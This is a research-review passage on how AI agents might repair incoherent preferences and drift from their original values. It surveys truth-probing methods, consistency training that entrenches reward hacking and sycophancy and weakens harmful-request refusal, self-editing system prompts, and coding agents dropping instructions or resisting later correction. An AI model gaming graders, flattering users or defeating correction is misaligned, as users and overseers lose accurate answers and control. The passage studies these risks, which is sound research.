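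The same problem affects attempts to find out what a model believes by looking for consistent patterns inside it. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. It turns each statement into a pair of prompts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and feeds the model's activations for both to the probe. The probe gives the two prompts scores, p and q, between 0 and 1. Training minimises

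(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1, as probabilities for a claim and its negation should. The second term pushes the lower score towards zero, so that the probe can't give every claim a score of 0.5.

Truth is only one of many features that make both terms zero. With 100 statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to give one prompt in each pair a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, and all of them are perfect solutions. A probe could also make both terms zero by detecting the word "Yes", so the method subtracts the average activation for each ending before training. If a probe tracks truth perfectly, reversing all its scores keeps both terms at zero, so the method can't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false".

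The probe can only use features that the model's activations represent in a simple form, which rules out most of those solutions but not other prominent features. Suppose each prompt mentions a character's opinion about whether a statement is true. For every pair, exactly one of "Yes" and "No" agrees with the character, so a probe that detects agreement satisfies the training objective just as well as one that detects truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can make this mistake.

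In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximization, a method that uses more of the model's knowledge. It searches for true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On small training sets, fine-tuning a model on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning it on correct ones. This is good evidence that a model's mutually consistent judgments can match the truth when truth is the most prominent pattern in the data.

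In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how features unrelated to correctness affect methods that need no correct labels. They tested several of these methods on two Llama 3.1 models, including CCS and a relative of Wen's method that takes less compute, along with probes trained on easy labelled examples. In one test, the model had to identify the correct solution to a maths problem, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually reduced it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the model represents a character's agreement more prominently than punctuation or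 tense.

In another test, the prompts asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. The methods were also overconfident about statements with no factual answer. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, the scores for the value judgments were spread almost as widely as those for the maths.

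Labels from easy examples can sometimes help where consistency is not enough. The researchers tested whether several methods could separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. On the larger model, a probe trained only on simple comparisons of numbers ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method got above 75%. On the smaller model, the same probe managed only 67%. Combining easy labels with consistency, or pooling many probes, helped in some tests, but no approach was reliable in all of them.

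### Training models to agree with themselves

The largest experiment on consistency and values asked whether consistency training makes a badly behaved model better or worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, built 108 deliberately misaligned models from seven open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each of them one of four faults:

| Fault | What the model does |
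|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how a task is graded, for instance by hard-coding the answers to test cases |
| Emergent misalignment | Behaves harmfully in general after training on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips |
| Spurious correlation | Relies on a misleading shortcut, such as rating a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance |
| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong answer to a maths problem |

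They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, none of which uses correct answers from people:

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three answers it generates |
| Diverse decoding | The best of several answers generated in different ways, as judged by a separate model |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that agree across at least two formats |
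| Self-refinement | Its own revision of a first draft |
| Self-rewarding | Its own answers, labelled with scores it gives them |
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | Its answer to a plain prompt, which it must repeat when the prompt contains a misleading cue |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | Its internal activations on a plain prompt, which it must reproduce when the prompt contains a misleading cue |

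Across 602 runs, the effect depended on the fault. Taking all the methods together, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Spurious correlations were as likely to rise as to fall. ACT and BCT had the largest effects. The table shows the average change in how often the model misbehaved, in percentage points, with the share of runs that improved in brackets:

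| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

Treating ACT as a repair helps explain the rise in sycophancy. When a model responds differently to a plain prompt and a misleading one, changing either response would make the two agree. ACT always keeps the plain response and changes the other, so it can help or harm, depending on whether the plain response is good. Earlier studies used it to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, whose responses to plain prompts are usually honest. But the models with this fault were often sycophantic on plain prompts too, so the training spread the fault to more situations.

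Africa and Mani propose that consistency training tends to remove brittle behaviour and strengthen behaviour that stays the same across prompts. Their reward-hacking models misbehaved in many different ways, while their sycophantic models agreed and gave praise in much the same way each time. To measure this variation, they compared the training answers that a smaller and a larger model generated for the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

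The reductions may not come from consistency, though. As a control, the researchers trained models on one of their own answers to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. This lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8, and each fell in most runs. So retraining a model on its own output seems to explain much of the first five methods' effect on these two faults. It doesn't explain ACT's much larger 55-point reduction in reward hacking.

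The results for sycophancy were different. The control barely changed it (−0.7 points), while self-confidence raised it by 4.2 points and self-refinement by 7.8. This suggests that the increase comes from selecting or refining answers.

A theorem in the paper describes when selection should have this effect. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer 40% of the time, and sycophantic answers always score higher than honest ones. If the model keeps the highest-scoring of three answers, it keeps an honest one only when all three are honest, so the rate of sycophancy rises to 78%. If sycophantic answers always score lower, the rate falls to 6%. If scores are unrelated to sycophancy, the rate stays at 40%.

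In most of the experiments, however, an answer's score had little to do with whether it was misaligned. In a test on reward hacking, generating a single answer worked about as well as choosing among up to sixteen. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effects come from a change in the overall style and content of the training answers. That fits the reward hacking results but only partly explains the rise in sycophancy.

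The danger also seems smaller for models that have already had ordinary instruction training. Among the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models, which have learned only to predict text, and changed it by −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Most people use instruction-tuned models, but developers often start from base models, and the order of the two kinds of training could matter.

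However, consistency training also made the misaligned models more likely to comply with harmful requests, a problem outside the four faults. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which tests for such compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score went up in 489 of 494 runs. The models had hardly complied with such requests before, so the training weakened a safeguard that it was not supposed to affect.

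It is also uncertain how the results change with scale. In exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training removed emergent misalignment completely but increased reward hacking, and the researchers ran each of these experiments only once. They also created all the faults artificially and did not test models that deceive people in pursuit of a goal. They expect such deception to be stable across prompts, in which case consistency training might strengthen it.

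These results show that a repair can stay close to a model's existing behaviour and still make that behaviour worse. The models learned mainly from their own outputs, which is about as conservative as training can be, and the sycophantic ones usually became more sycophantic. But the results concern agreement between a model's answers, so they don't show what would happen if training removed its preference cycles.

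### Training in a chosen preference

A developer can also choose a coherent preference and train a model to have it. After measuring their models' attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion. Its choices then matched the targets closely.

None of these targets is more coherent than the others. For example, suppose a model scores each investment by its expected return minus some multiple of its variance (the square of the standard deviation). The first investment has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the second has 12% and 20%. If the multiple is 2, the first scores 0.03 and the second 0.04, so the model chooses the second, riskier one. If the multiple is 3, the scores are 0.02 and 0, so it chooses the first, safer one. Both rules give every investment a single score, so neither can produce a cycle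 of preferences.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an arbitrary repair, since the researchers chose the target instead of basing it on the model's earlier choices. But the models' choices were already almost perfectly transitive, so the training had little incoherence to repair. The experiment shows that somebody else can replace a model's preference with another coherent one, but not that a model trying to become coherent would replace its own preferences so freely.

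### When models rewrite their own instructions

Two experiments let models change the instructions that describe their values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, six models started with an empty system prompt (the instructions a model reads before every conversation). They could draft a new prompt, test it in trial conversations, and adopt it or stop. In some runs the models had no goal, in some they were told to make themselves happier, and in others they were told to make themselves better in whatever way they chose.

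The stable core of stated values was clarity, curiosity and honesty. Each appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt onwards. When the researcher asked five of the models about their values without any self-editing, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value.

The stability was far from complete. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped the vocabulary for at least one of four core values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty. In one of the happiness runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed instructions about how to apply its values as unnecessary and cut its prompt from 371 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

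This looks a little like the systematization that Richard Ngo describes, in which a few simple principles replace many specific ones. The words for helpfulness and uncertainty disappeared. The model's own tests showed no loss of ability, but its training, which the edits couldn't change, may have preserved the missing values.

Both Claude models stopped editing by themselves in all their runs, usually after a few changes, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. The study calls stopping "convergence", but a model that stops may still have incoherent values, and the experiment didn't test whether its preferences contained cycles.

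In the second experiment, the values affected practical work. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions. A short statement of values in its instructions guided the choices the task left open. The "openness" version told the agent to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones, while the "conservation" version leaned toward the small, safe ones.

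When the values stayed fixed, they affected both the agents' scores and the programs they wrote. On a geometry problem from a programming contest, all ten openness runs scored higher than all ten conservation runs. The conservation agents all kept to a column-by-column search, while the openness agents all moved to a more flexible method.

The researchers then let the agents edit their values between sessions on the same problem. The spread in average scores between agents with different starting values shrank to about a third. Agents that started with openness values did worse than before, and those that started with conservation values did better.

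The agents' scores converged, but this doesn't show that their values did. Agents can reach similar scores by following different values, or by relying less on their values and more on notes about the task. Most of the edited value statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

The result suggests that starting values have less influence once an agent can revise them. This may not contradict Omohundro's argument that an agent would protect the values it began with. These values were advice about how to work, and the agent still had a separate aim of solving the problem well, so rewriting them may have been closer to changing a method than a goal. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of an agent's values. Self-editing made the best-performing values less effective, and values that an AI system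 distilled from research papers did no better than having none. However, the original value statements were only partly human work. A language model drafted them from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and the researchers then edited them over several rounds.

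## How far could cheap repair move an agent's values, and what would limit it?

An agent that becomes coherent carelessly can lose much of what it used to value. The argument that capable agents will do this has five premises:

1. Something presses the agent to become coherent.
2. Finding the closest repair costs too much.
3. Faster methods lose too many of the agent's original attitudes.
4. The agent gives little weight to keeping those attitudes.
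5. Nobody corrects the result.

The argument doesn't need all five. An agent that gives no weight to its old preferences won't look for the closest repair, so it doesn't matter how hard that repair is to find. The difficulty matters only if the agent wants to stay close to its old preferences and finding a close repair is too hard for it.

### How strong is the pressure?

Exploitation and competition push agents towards coherence, but they haven't yet made language models coherent. Ajayi and colleagues tested models on 100 "ladders", each a series of outcomes that differ only in degree, such as larger and larger donations. Each model compared every rung with 30 other statements. If its values were coherent, each rung would win more of these comparisons than the rung below. After seeing the results, the researchers questioned whether the models have coherent values. Earlier work had fitted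 utility functions to models' stated preferences, but a function can fit a fixed list of answers and still fail on new cases.

People may push agents toward coherence harder than markets do. Ajayi and colleagues argue that nobody can trust or cooperate with an agent whose values don't fit together, so it is important to measure and improve coherence. But developers who do this can also check what the agent ends up valuing, so its values are less likely to drift unnoticed. Drift is more of a concern when the pressure comes from competition or from the agent itself.

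### When is the closest repair out of reach?

Suppose an agent compares every pair of 20 options, giving it 190 preferences, and could become coherent by reversing three of them. The exact method that works up from small groups of options finds the smallest repair in about ten million steps, which take a computer seconds.

An even quicker method works when the agent compares every pair of options. Any incoherence then includes a cycle of three options, and every repair must flip at least one of the three preferences in that cycle. The agent can try flipping each in turn, look for another three-option cycle in the result, and repeat. If three flips are enough, the agent will find them after examining at most 40 sets of preferences (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), however many options it has. This maximum roughly triples with each extra flip, reaching about 89,000 sets for ten flips and about 300 trillion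 for thirty.

The closest repair is therefore out of reach only for an agent that has many options and is also thoroughly incoherent. Test problems for ranking methods fit this picture. Fagiolo, Baioletti and Santucci (2026), in *Linear Ordering Problem*, list how many of the standard ones have a solution that somebody has proved optimal. In these problems some preferences count for more than others:

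| Test problems | Items to rank | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Economic tables, 1959–1979 | 44–79 | 50 of 50 |
| Random, weights from 0 to 250,000 | 75 | 25 of 25 |
| Random, one direction favoured | 40–50 | 71 of 90 |
| The same, with some weights removed | 100–250 | 30 of 30 |
| Random, weights from 0 to 100 | 100–500 | 0 of 100 |
| Enlarged copies of the economic tables | 150–250 | 0 of 78 |

The economic tables record what industries sell to one another, and the goal is to rank the industries so that as much of this trade as possible flows from higher-ranked industries to lower-ranked ones. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (Cameron, Charmot and Pulaj, 2021) reports that all the original tables have proven solutions, even though the best ranking of a developed economy typically fits only about 70% of the flows. Size alone doesn't determine whether a problem has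 been solved, since some random problems with 40 to 50 items remain unsolved.

The premise is more convincing for an agent with a vast number of options. Thirty yes-or-no features can describe more than a billion outcomes, too many for any agent to compare in pairs. The agent has to rank them by some formula, such as a weighted sum of the features, and finding the formula that best fits its scattered preferences can be very hard. Even a careful agent could then have to settle for a rough approximation.

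Even a rough approximation of the minimal repair preserves far more preferences than an arbitrary repair. For the agent with 20 options, ranking by number of wins takes at most 15 flips, five times the minimum of 3, while a random ranking takes 95 on average. The difficulty of finding the minimum could explain at most why an agent makes 15 flips instead of 3, but an agent that makes 95 hasn't tried to keep its preferences.

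### Ties, indifference and correction

An agent that finds a closest repair may find many others equally close. Fagiolo and colleagues cite other researchers' count of the optimal rankings for the 50 economic tables. Every table had more than one, only seven had fewer than 500, and 21 had more than 500,000. Weights didn't prevent these ties. One likely reason is that many pairs of industries trade little or nothing with each other, so their order hardly affects the total.

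Two rankings can fit the same results equally well and still lead to very different decisions. Cameron and colleagues ranked American football teams so that as few regular-season results as possible contradicted the ranking, then used the rankings to predict the playoffs. For 1999 they found two rankings that fitted the regular season equally well. One put the St. Louis Rams, who won the championship, second among the playoff teams and predicted 82% of the playoff games correctly. The other put the Rams last and predicted 27%. This was the most extreme year of fifty, and in 1992 the two rankings they compared both predicted 64%. But the 1999 result means that an agent could make the smallest possible change to its preferences and still act in ways it would never have expected.

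When several repairs tie, an agent that cares about its old values can compare them instead of taking the first one its program returns, as an indifferent agent would. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) studies methods for listing several optimal rankings so that a person can choose among them using criteria the votes don't capture, such as geographic balance.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes experiments with three models in which the agents' instructions conflicted with values such as security and privacy, while comments in the code urged the agents to break the instructions. The agents readily dropped instructions that went against security or privacy, but mostly resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. One model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted little except when pressed to trade privacy for usefulness. These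 experiments are indirect evidence on whether AI agents are indifferent between repairs, because no agent was asked to repair a cycle. They suggest that an agent may keep the values it holds strongly but easily give up the rest, which can include what its developers told it to do.

The premise that nobody corrects the result could hold even if people are paying attention. Once an agent has adopted a new ranking, that ranking will pass consistency checks. If Omohundro is right that agents protect their goals, the agent will also protect the new ranking, even if it picked that ranking at random. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent able to change how it learns, or which changes to itself it accepts, can keep performing well in the short term while making later corrections less effective. The argument is theoretical, but it describes one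 way a careless repair could become permanent.

The argument therefore depends mostly on indifference, ties and the lack of correction. An indifferent agent with twenty options can drift far even though it could have made a minimal repair in seconds.

### Putting numbers on drift

With 190 preferences, a random ranking usually reverses between about 64 and 126, with an average of 95. A minimal repair reverses three.

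The agent's choices change more often when it faces more options at once. If it used to have a favourite among the available options, a random ranking keeps that favourite on top half the time with two options, a fifth of the time with five, and a twentieth of the time with all twenty. On average, its new overall favourite is one it used to rank about halfway down.

The number of flips can be a poor measure of how much a repair changes the agent's choices. If all twenty options are always available, swapping the top two takes only one flip but changes every choice. Reversing the order of the bottom fifteen takes 105 flips, more than a random ranking makes on average, yet it changes none of the agent's choices as long as one of the top five is available.

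A better measure would weight each flip by how often the agent faces that choice and how much it loses by choosing differently. This measure would still depend on a forecast of those choices, because an option that is never available now may become available later, and the order of the bottom fifteen would then matter.

### Does drift happen once or keep going?

A coherent agent has no cycles left to repair, so this cause of drift stops after the first repair, but it can start again when new options arrive. Suppose the coffee drinker has settled on the ranking one, two, three by reversing only the preference for three lumps over one. Then the café adds hot chocolate, which the drinker likes better than coffee with one or two lumps but less than coffee with three.

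This creates a new cycle, because the drinker now prefers hot chocolate to one lump, one lump to three, and three lumps to hot chocolate. What the closest repair is depends on whether the drinker remembers the preference that the first repair reversed:

| What the drinker repairs | Closest ranking | Preferences it reverses, counting from the start |
|---|---|---|
| The current ranking plus the new preferences | Hot chocolate, one, two, three | Three over one, three over hot chocolate |
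| The original preferences plus the new ones | Three, hot chocolate, one, two | Two over three |

The forgetful drinker made the smallest possible change each time, a single flip, but the two flips together were more than necessary. Coffee with three lumps ended up last when it could have been first.

Small repairs can therefore add up. An agent that reverses three more of its 190 original preferences every year, and never changes any of them back, will have reversed about half after 32 years. Random repairs don't accumulate in this way. The first random ranking already reverses about half of the original preferences on average, and a second is on average no further from them.

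Each new repair should at least be easy to compute. When a twentieth option joins a coherent ranking of nineteen, the agent can put it at the top or the bottom, and one of these placements reverses at most nine of the nineteen new preferences. The minimal repair therefore reverses at most nine preferences, and the search through cycles of three examines fewer than 30,000 sets of preferences to find it.

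If an agent's credences are coherent and it updates them on new evidence by Bayes's rule, they stay coherent. The agent needs another repair only if it adopts credences in new claims without checking them against the old ones.

### Keeping a record and locking what matters

The simplest protection is to keep the original preferences on file, which for twenty options takes only 190 yes-or-no entries. The drawback is that adding a new option can change how the agent ranks the old ones. When hot chocolate is added, the drinker who keeps a record switches from preferring one lump to preferring three, although nothing about the coffee has changed. Someone who controls the menu could use this to change the drinker's mind about the old options. The record also helps only if somebody consults it, and an agent that has already drifted may see no reason to, so it is safer for someone else to keep a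 copy.

A stronger protection is to lock certain preferences so that no repair can change them. In the main experiments by Liang and colleagues, the software restored the coding agent's statement of values and its safety rules at the start of every session, so no edit carried over to the next. When the researchers let agents revise their values, they kept the safety rules locked.

A lock preserves bad values as firmly as good ones. On the geometry problem, where typical scores were around 550,000 points, the lock raised the scores of agents with "openness" values by about 15,000 points on average, but lowered those of agents with "conservation" values by about 25,000. Locked preferences can also contain a cycle.

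Giving important preferences extra weight is more flexible than locking them, but it lets other people manipulate the agent. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* warns that anyone who can add comments to a program could invent a security problem to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions. The more weight an agent gives to a value, the more it will give up to protect it when somebody falsely claims it is at stake.

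### Acting only on what the closest repairs share

When several repairs are equally close, an agent can choose to act only on the preferences that appear in all of them. In 1999 Marcelo Arenas and co-authors proposed the same approach for databases with contradictory records. Under this method, now known as consistent query answering, the database reports only what is true in every minimal repair. In an example from *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, an employee called P. Jones has a salary of 3,000 in every repair, so the database can report that salary.

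How much survives a repair depends on what counts as minimal. Lopatenko and Bertossi (2016), in *Complexity of Consistent Query Answering in Databases*, give an example in symbols that also works with a shop's orders. Suppose each customer can have only one home town, but one order lists a customer's town as Leeds and two others list it as York. If minimal means the fewest deletions, the only minimal repair is to delete the Leeds order, so both York orders survive. A looser definition counts a repair as minimal if every deletion is necessary. Deleting both York orders then also qualifies, because restoring either would bring back the conflict. No order survives both repairs, so the database can report none of the three.

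The same is true of preferences. The five-option agent has a single repair with the fewest flips, which settles all ten of its preferences. But it has nine rankings without needless flips, and no pair of options appears in the same order in all nine. In general, if an agent compares every pair, the rankings without needless flips agree only on preferences between options in different tangles. This cautious policy is therefore easy to follow, but it gives the agent no guidance inside a tangle.

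The stricter definition can give much more guidance. Cameron and colleagues combined five measures of quality for ten American colleges and found six optimal rankings. All six put Williams first and Pomona second, and they agree on 42 of the 45 pairs of colleges. The five measures split evenly on the other three pairs, so the agent would suspend judgment only where its evidence favors neither college. For the coffee drinker, however, the closest repairs have nothing in common.

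Finding what the closest repairs share can be harder than finding one of them. With thirty options, the minimum number of flips is between 0 and 217, so an agent could find that number with eight questions such as "Is there a ranking with at most 100 flips?" A ninth question would settle whether any ranking with the minimum number puts a given option first. Each question is NP-hard. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, proved that deciding whether an option comes first in some minimal repair is as hard as any problem that a fast method could solve with a modest number of such questions. Computer scientists strongly suspect that the class of problems solvable this way includes some harder than any in NP. For twenty options this difficulty matters little in practice, because the agent can run the exact method once to find the minimum and once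 for each pair it wants to check.

Agents can also avoid listing all the tied rankings. Cameron and colleagues wrote a program that finds two optimal rankings as far apart as possible. For the colleges, those two differ on three pairs, so the choice of ranking matters little.

The records a database has kept also affect how it resolves later conflicts. If both York orders are still there when a new order lists the customer's town as Hull, the smallest repair keeps York, but if an earlier clean-up left only one York order, the two towns are tied. Lopatenko and Bertossi prove that finding what the smallest repairs have in common takes polynomial time when a consistent database receives a few updates, but is NP-hard for an old and badly contradictory database. An agent that deals with conflicts as they arise therefore has an easier task than one that lets them accumulate.

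### Leaving gaps

An agent can't get a preference wrong if it has withdrawn it. If it follows Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences, it can leave the options unranked without losing money to a trader. But it must still choose between them, and if it chooses at random, it may behave much like an agent that has adopted an arbitrary ranking. The difference is that it can stop choosing at random once it has a reason to prefer one option.

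Sometimes the agent can postpone the choice and work out what it values. A theorem in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) shows that acting without refining one's values can be strictly worse than refining them first. The paper also uses refinement to resolve apparent dilemmas between values that seem impossible to compare. In practice, thinking takes time, and the agent must be able to distinguish understanding its values better from changing them.

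### Settling for approximate coherence

An agent can also stop partway to coherence. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed in 2017 that if an agent with incoherent credences moves any part of the way along a straight line to the closest coherent ones, it becomes less incoherent and its penalty for inaccuracy falls in every possible world. The result holds for a broad class of scoring rules that includes the Brier score, as long as the measure of distance matches the rule.

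Suppose the agent with credences of 0.3 in rain, 0.8 in warmth and 0.5 in both goes halfway to its closest repair, to 0.35, 0.8 and 0.45. These are its Brier penalties:

| World | Original | Halfway | Closest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 0.78 | 0.765 | 0.76 |
| Cold and rainy | 1.38 | 1.265 | 1.16 |
| Warm and dry | 0.38 | 0.365 | 0.36 |
| Cold and dry | 0.98 | 0.965 | 0.96 |

Making half the move brings three quarters of the improvement in every world except the cold and rainy one, where it brings about half. It also cuts the amount a bookmaker is sure to win with the bets described earlier from 20 cents to 10.

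Becoming less incoherent in some other way carries no such guarantee. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.2 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation. Raising the first credence to 0.9 would make the agent much less incoherent, since the two would add up to 1.1 instead of 0.4. But if the claim is false, the agent's Brier penalty would rise from 0.68 to 1.45.

Even the guaranteed path can lead away from what the agent knows. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses someone who has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails, and who knows that it lands heads 20% of the time. The closest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Now the bettor must choose between two gambles:

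| Gamble | Heads | Tails | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

With a credence of 0.2 in heads, the bettor picks G, the better gamble. After moving to 0.5, they expect 3.5 from F and 2.5 from G, so they pick F and do worse. The change protects them from Dutch books, but it replaces a correct credence with a wrong one. The right repair is 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails, which is twice as far from their original credences by squared distance. Konek concludes that researchers should judge credences by how well they guide decisions, not by how little a bookmaker can extract.

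Approximate coherence may also not last. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that updating by Bayes's rule can make an incoherent agent either more or less coherent, depending on what it learns. If the agent in the weather example learns that it is warm, it divides its credence in "rain and warmth" by its credence in warmth, which gives a coherent result of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, for rain. If it learns instead that it is raining, the same rule gives 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, for warmth, which is too high to be a credence. De Bona and Staffel's *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021) looks for a better rule by extending an argument about bets made before and after an agent learns something. The extended argument provides a property to aim for in a plan for updating, even when the agent starts out incoherent.

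### Weighing money pumps against drift

Should an agent accept some losses to traders to avoid changing its values? Suppose the earlier agent, with 20 options and a minimal repair of three flips, makes 1,000 choices a year between two options and meets every pair equally often. Whenever it goes against one of its original preferences, it loses something it would originally have paid ten cents to keep. Traders take a penny from it 365 times a year by exploiting three separate cycles, 300 times with the first, 50 with the second and 15 with the third. Each flip in the minimal repair would break one of these cycles.

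| Policy | Flips | Yearly loss from drift | Yearly loss to traders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay incoherent | 0 | $0.00 | $3.65 | $3.65 |
| Break only the first cycle | 1 | $0.53 | $0.65 | $1.18 |
| Minimal repair | 3 | $1.58 | $0.00 | $1.58 |
| Rank by wins, worst case | 15 | $7.89 | $0.00 | $7.89 |
| Random ranking | 95 | $50.00 | $0.00 | $50.00 |

The best policy here is to break the one cycle that traders exploit heavily and leave the other two alone. A random ranking loses the agent far more than the traders took.

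Heavier exploitation would make even a random ranking better than staying incoherent. If a trading program could take a penny every second, the agent would lose more than $50 in an hour and a half. But the minimal repair would stop the same losses and cost $48.42 a year less in drift. However strong the pressure to become coherent, a random ranking is better than the minimal repair only if finding the minimal repair costs more than that difference. This agent needs to examine at most 40 sets of preferences to find it, which costs a tiny fraction of a cent.

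How much is at stake in each flip matters more than the number of flips. Each pair comes up about five times a year, so if one of the three flips reversed a preference worth $100 to the agent, that flip alone would cost over $500 a year. The agent would then lose less by leaving that cycle in place and paying the traders, or by breaking it by giving up a less important preference.

All these losses are measured by the agent's original preferences. Once it has adopted a random ranking, it no longer regards the $50 as a loss, and it would pay to keep the preferences that caused it. The calculation can therefore influence the agent only before the repair, and afterwards only people who relied on the old values will notice the loss.
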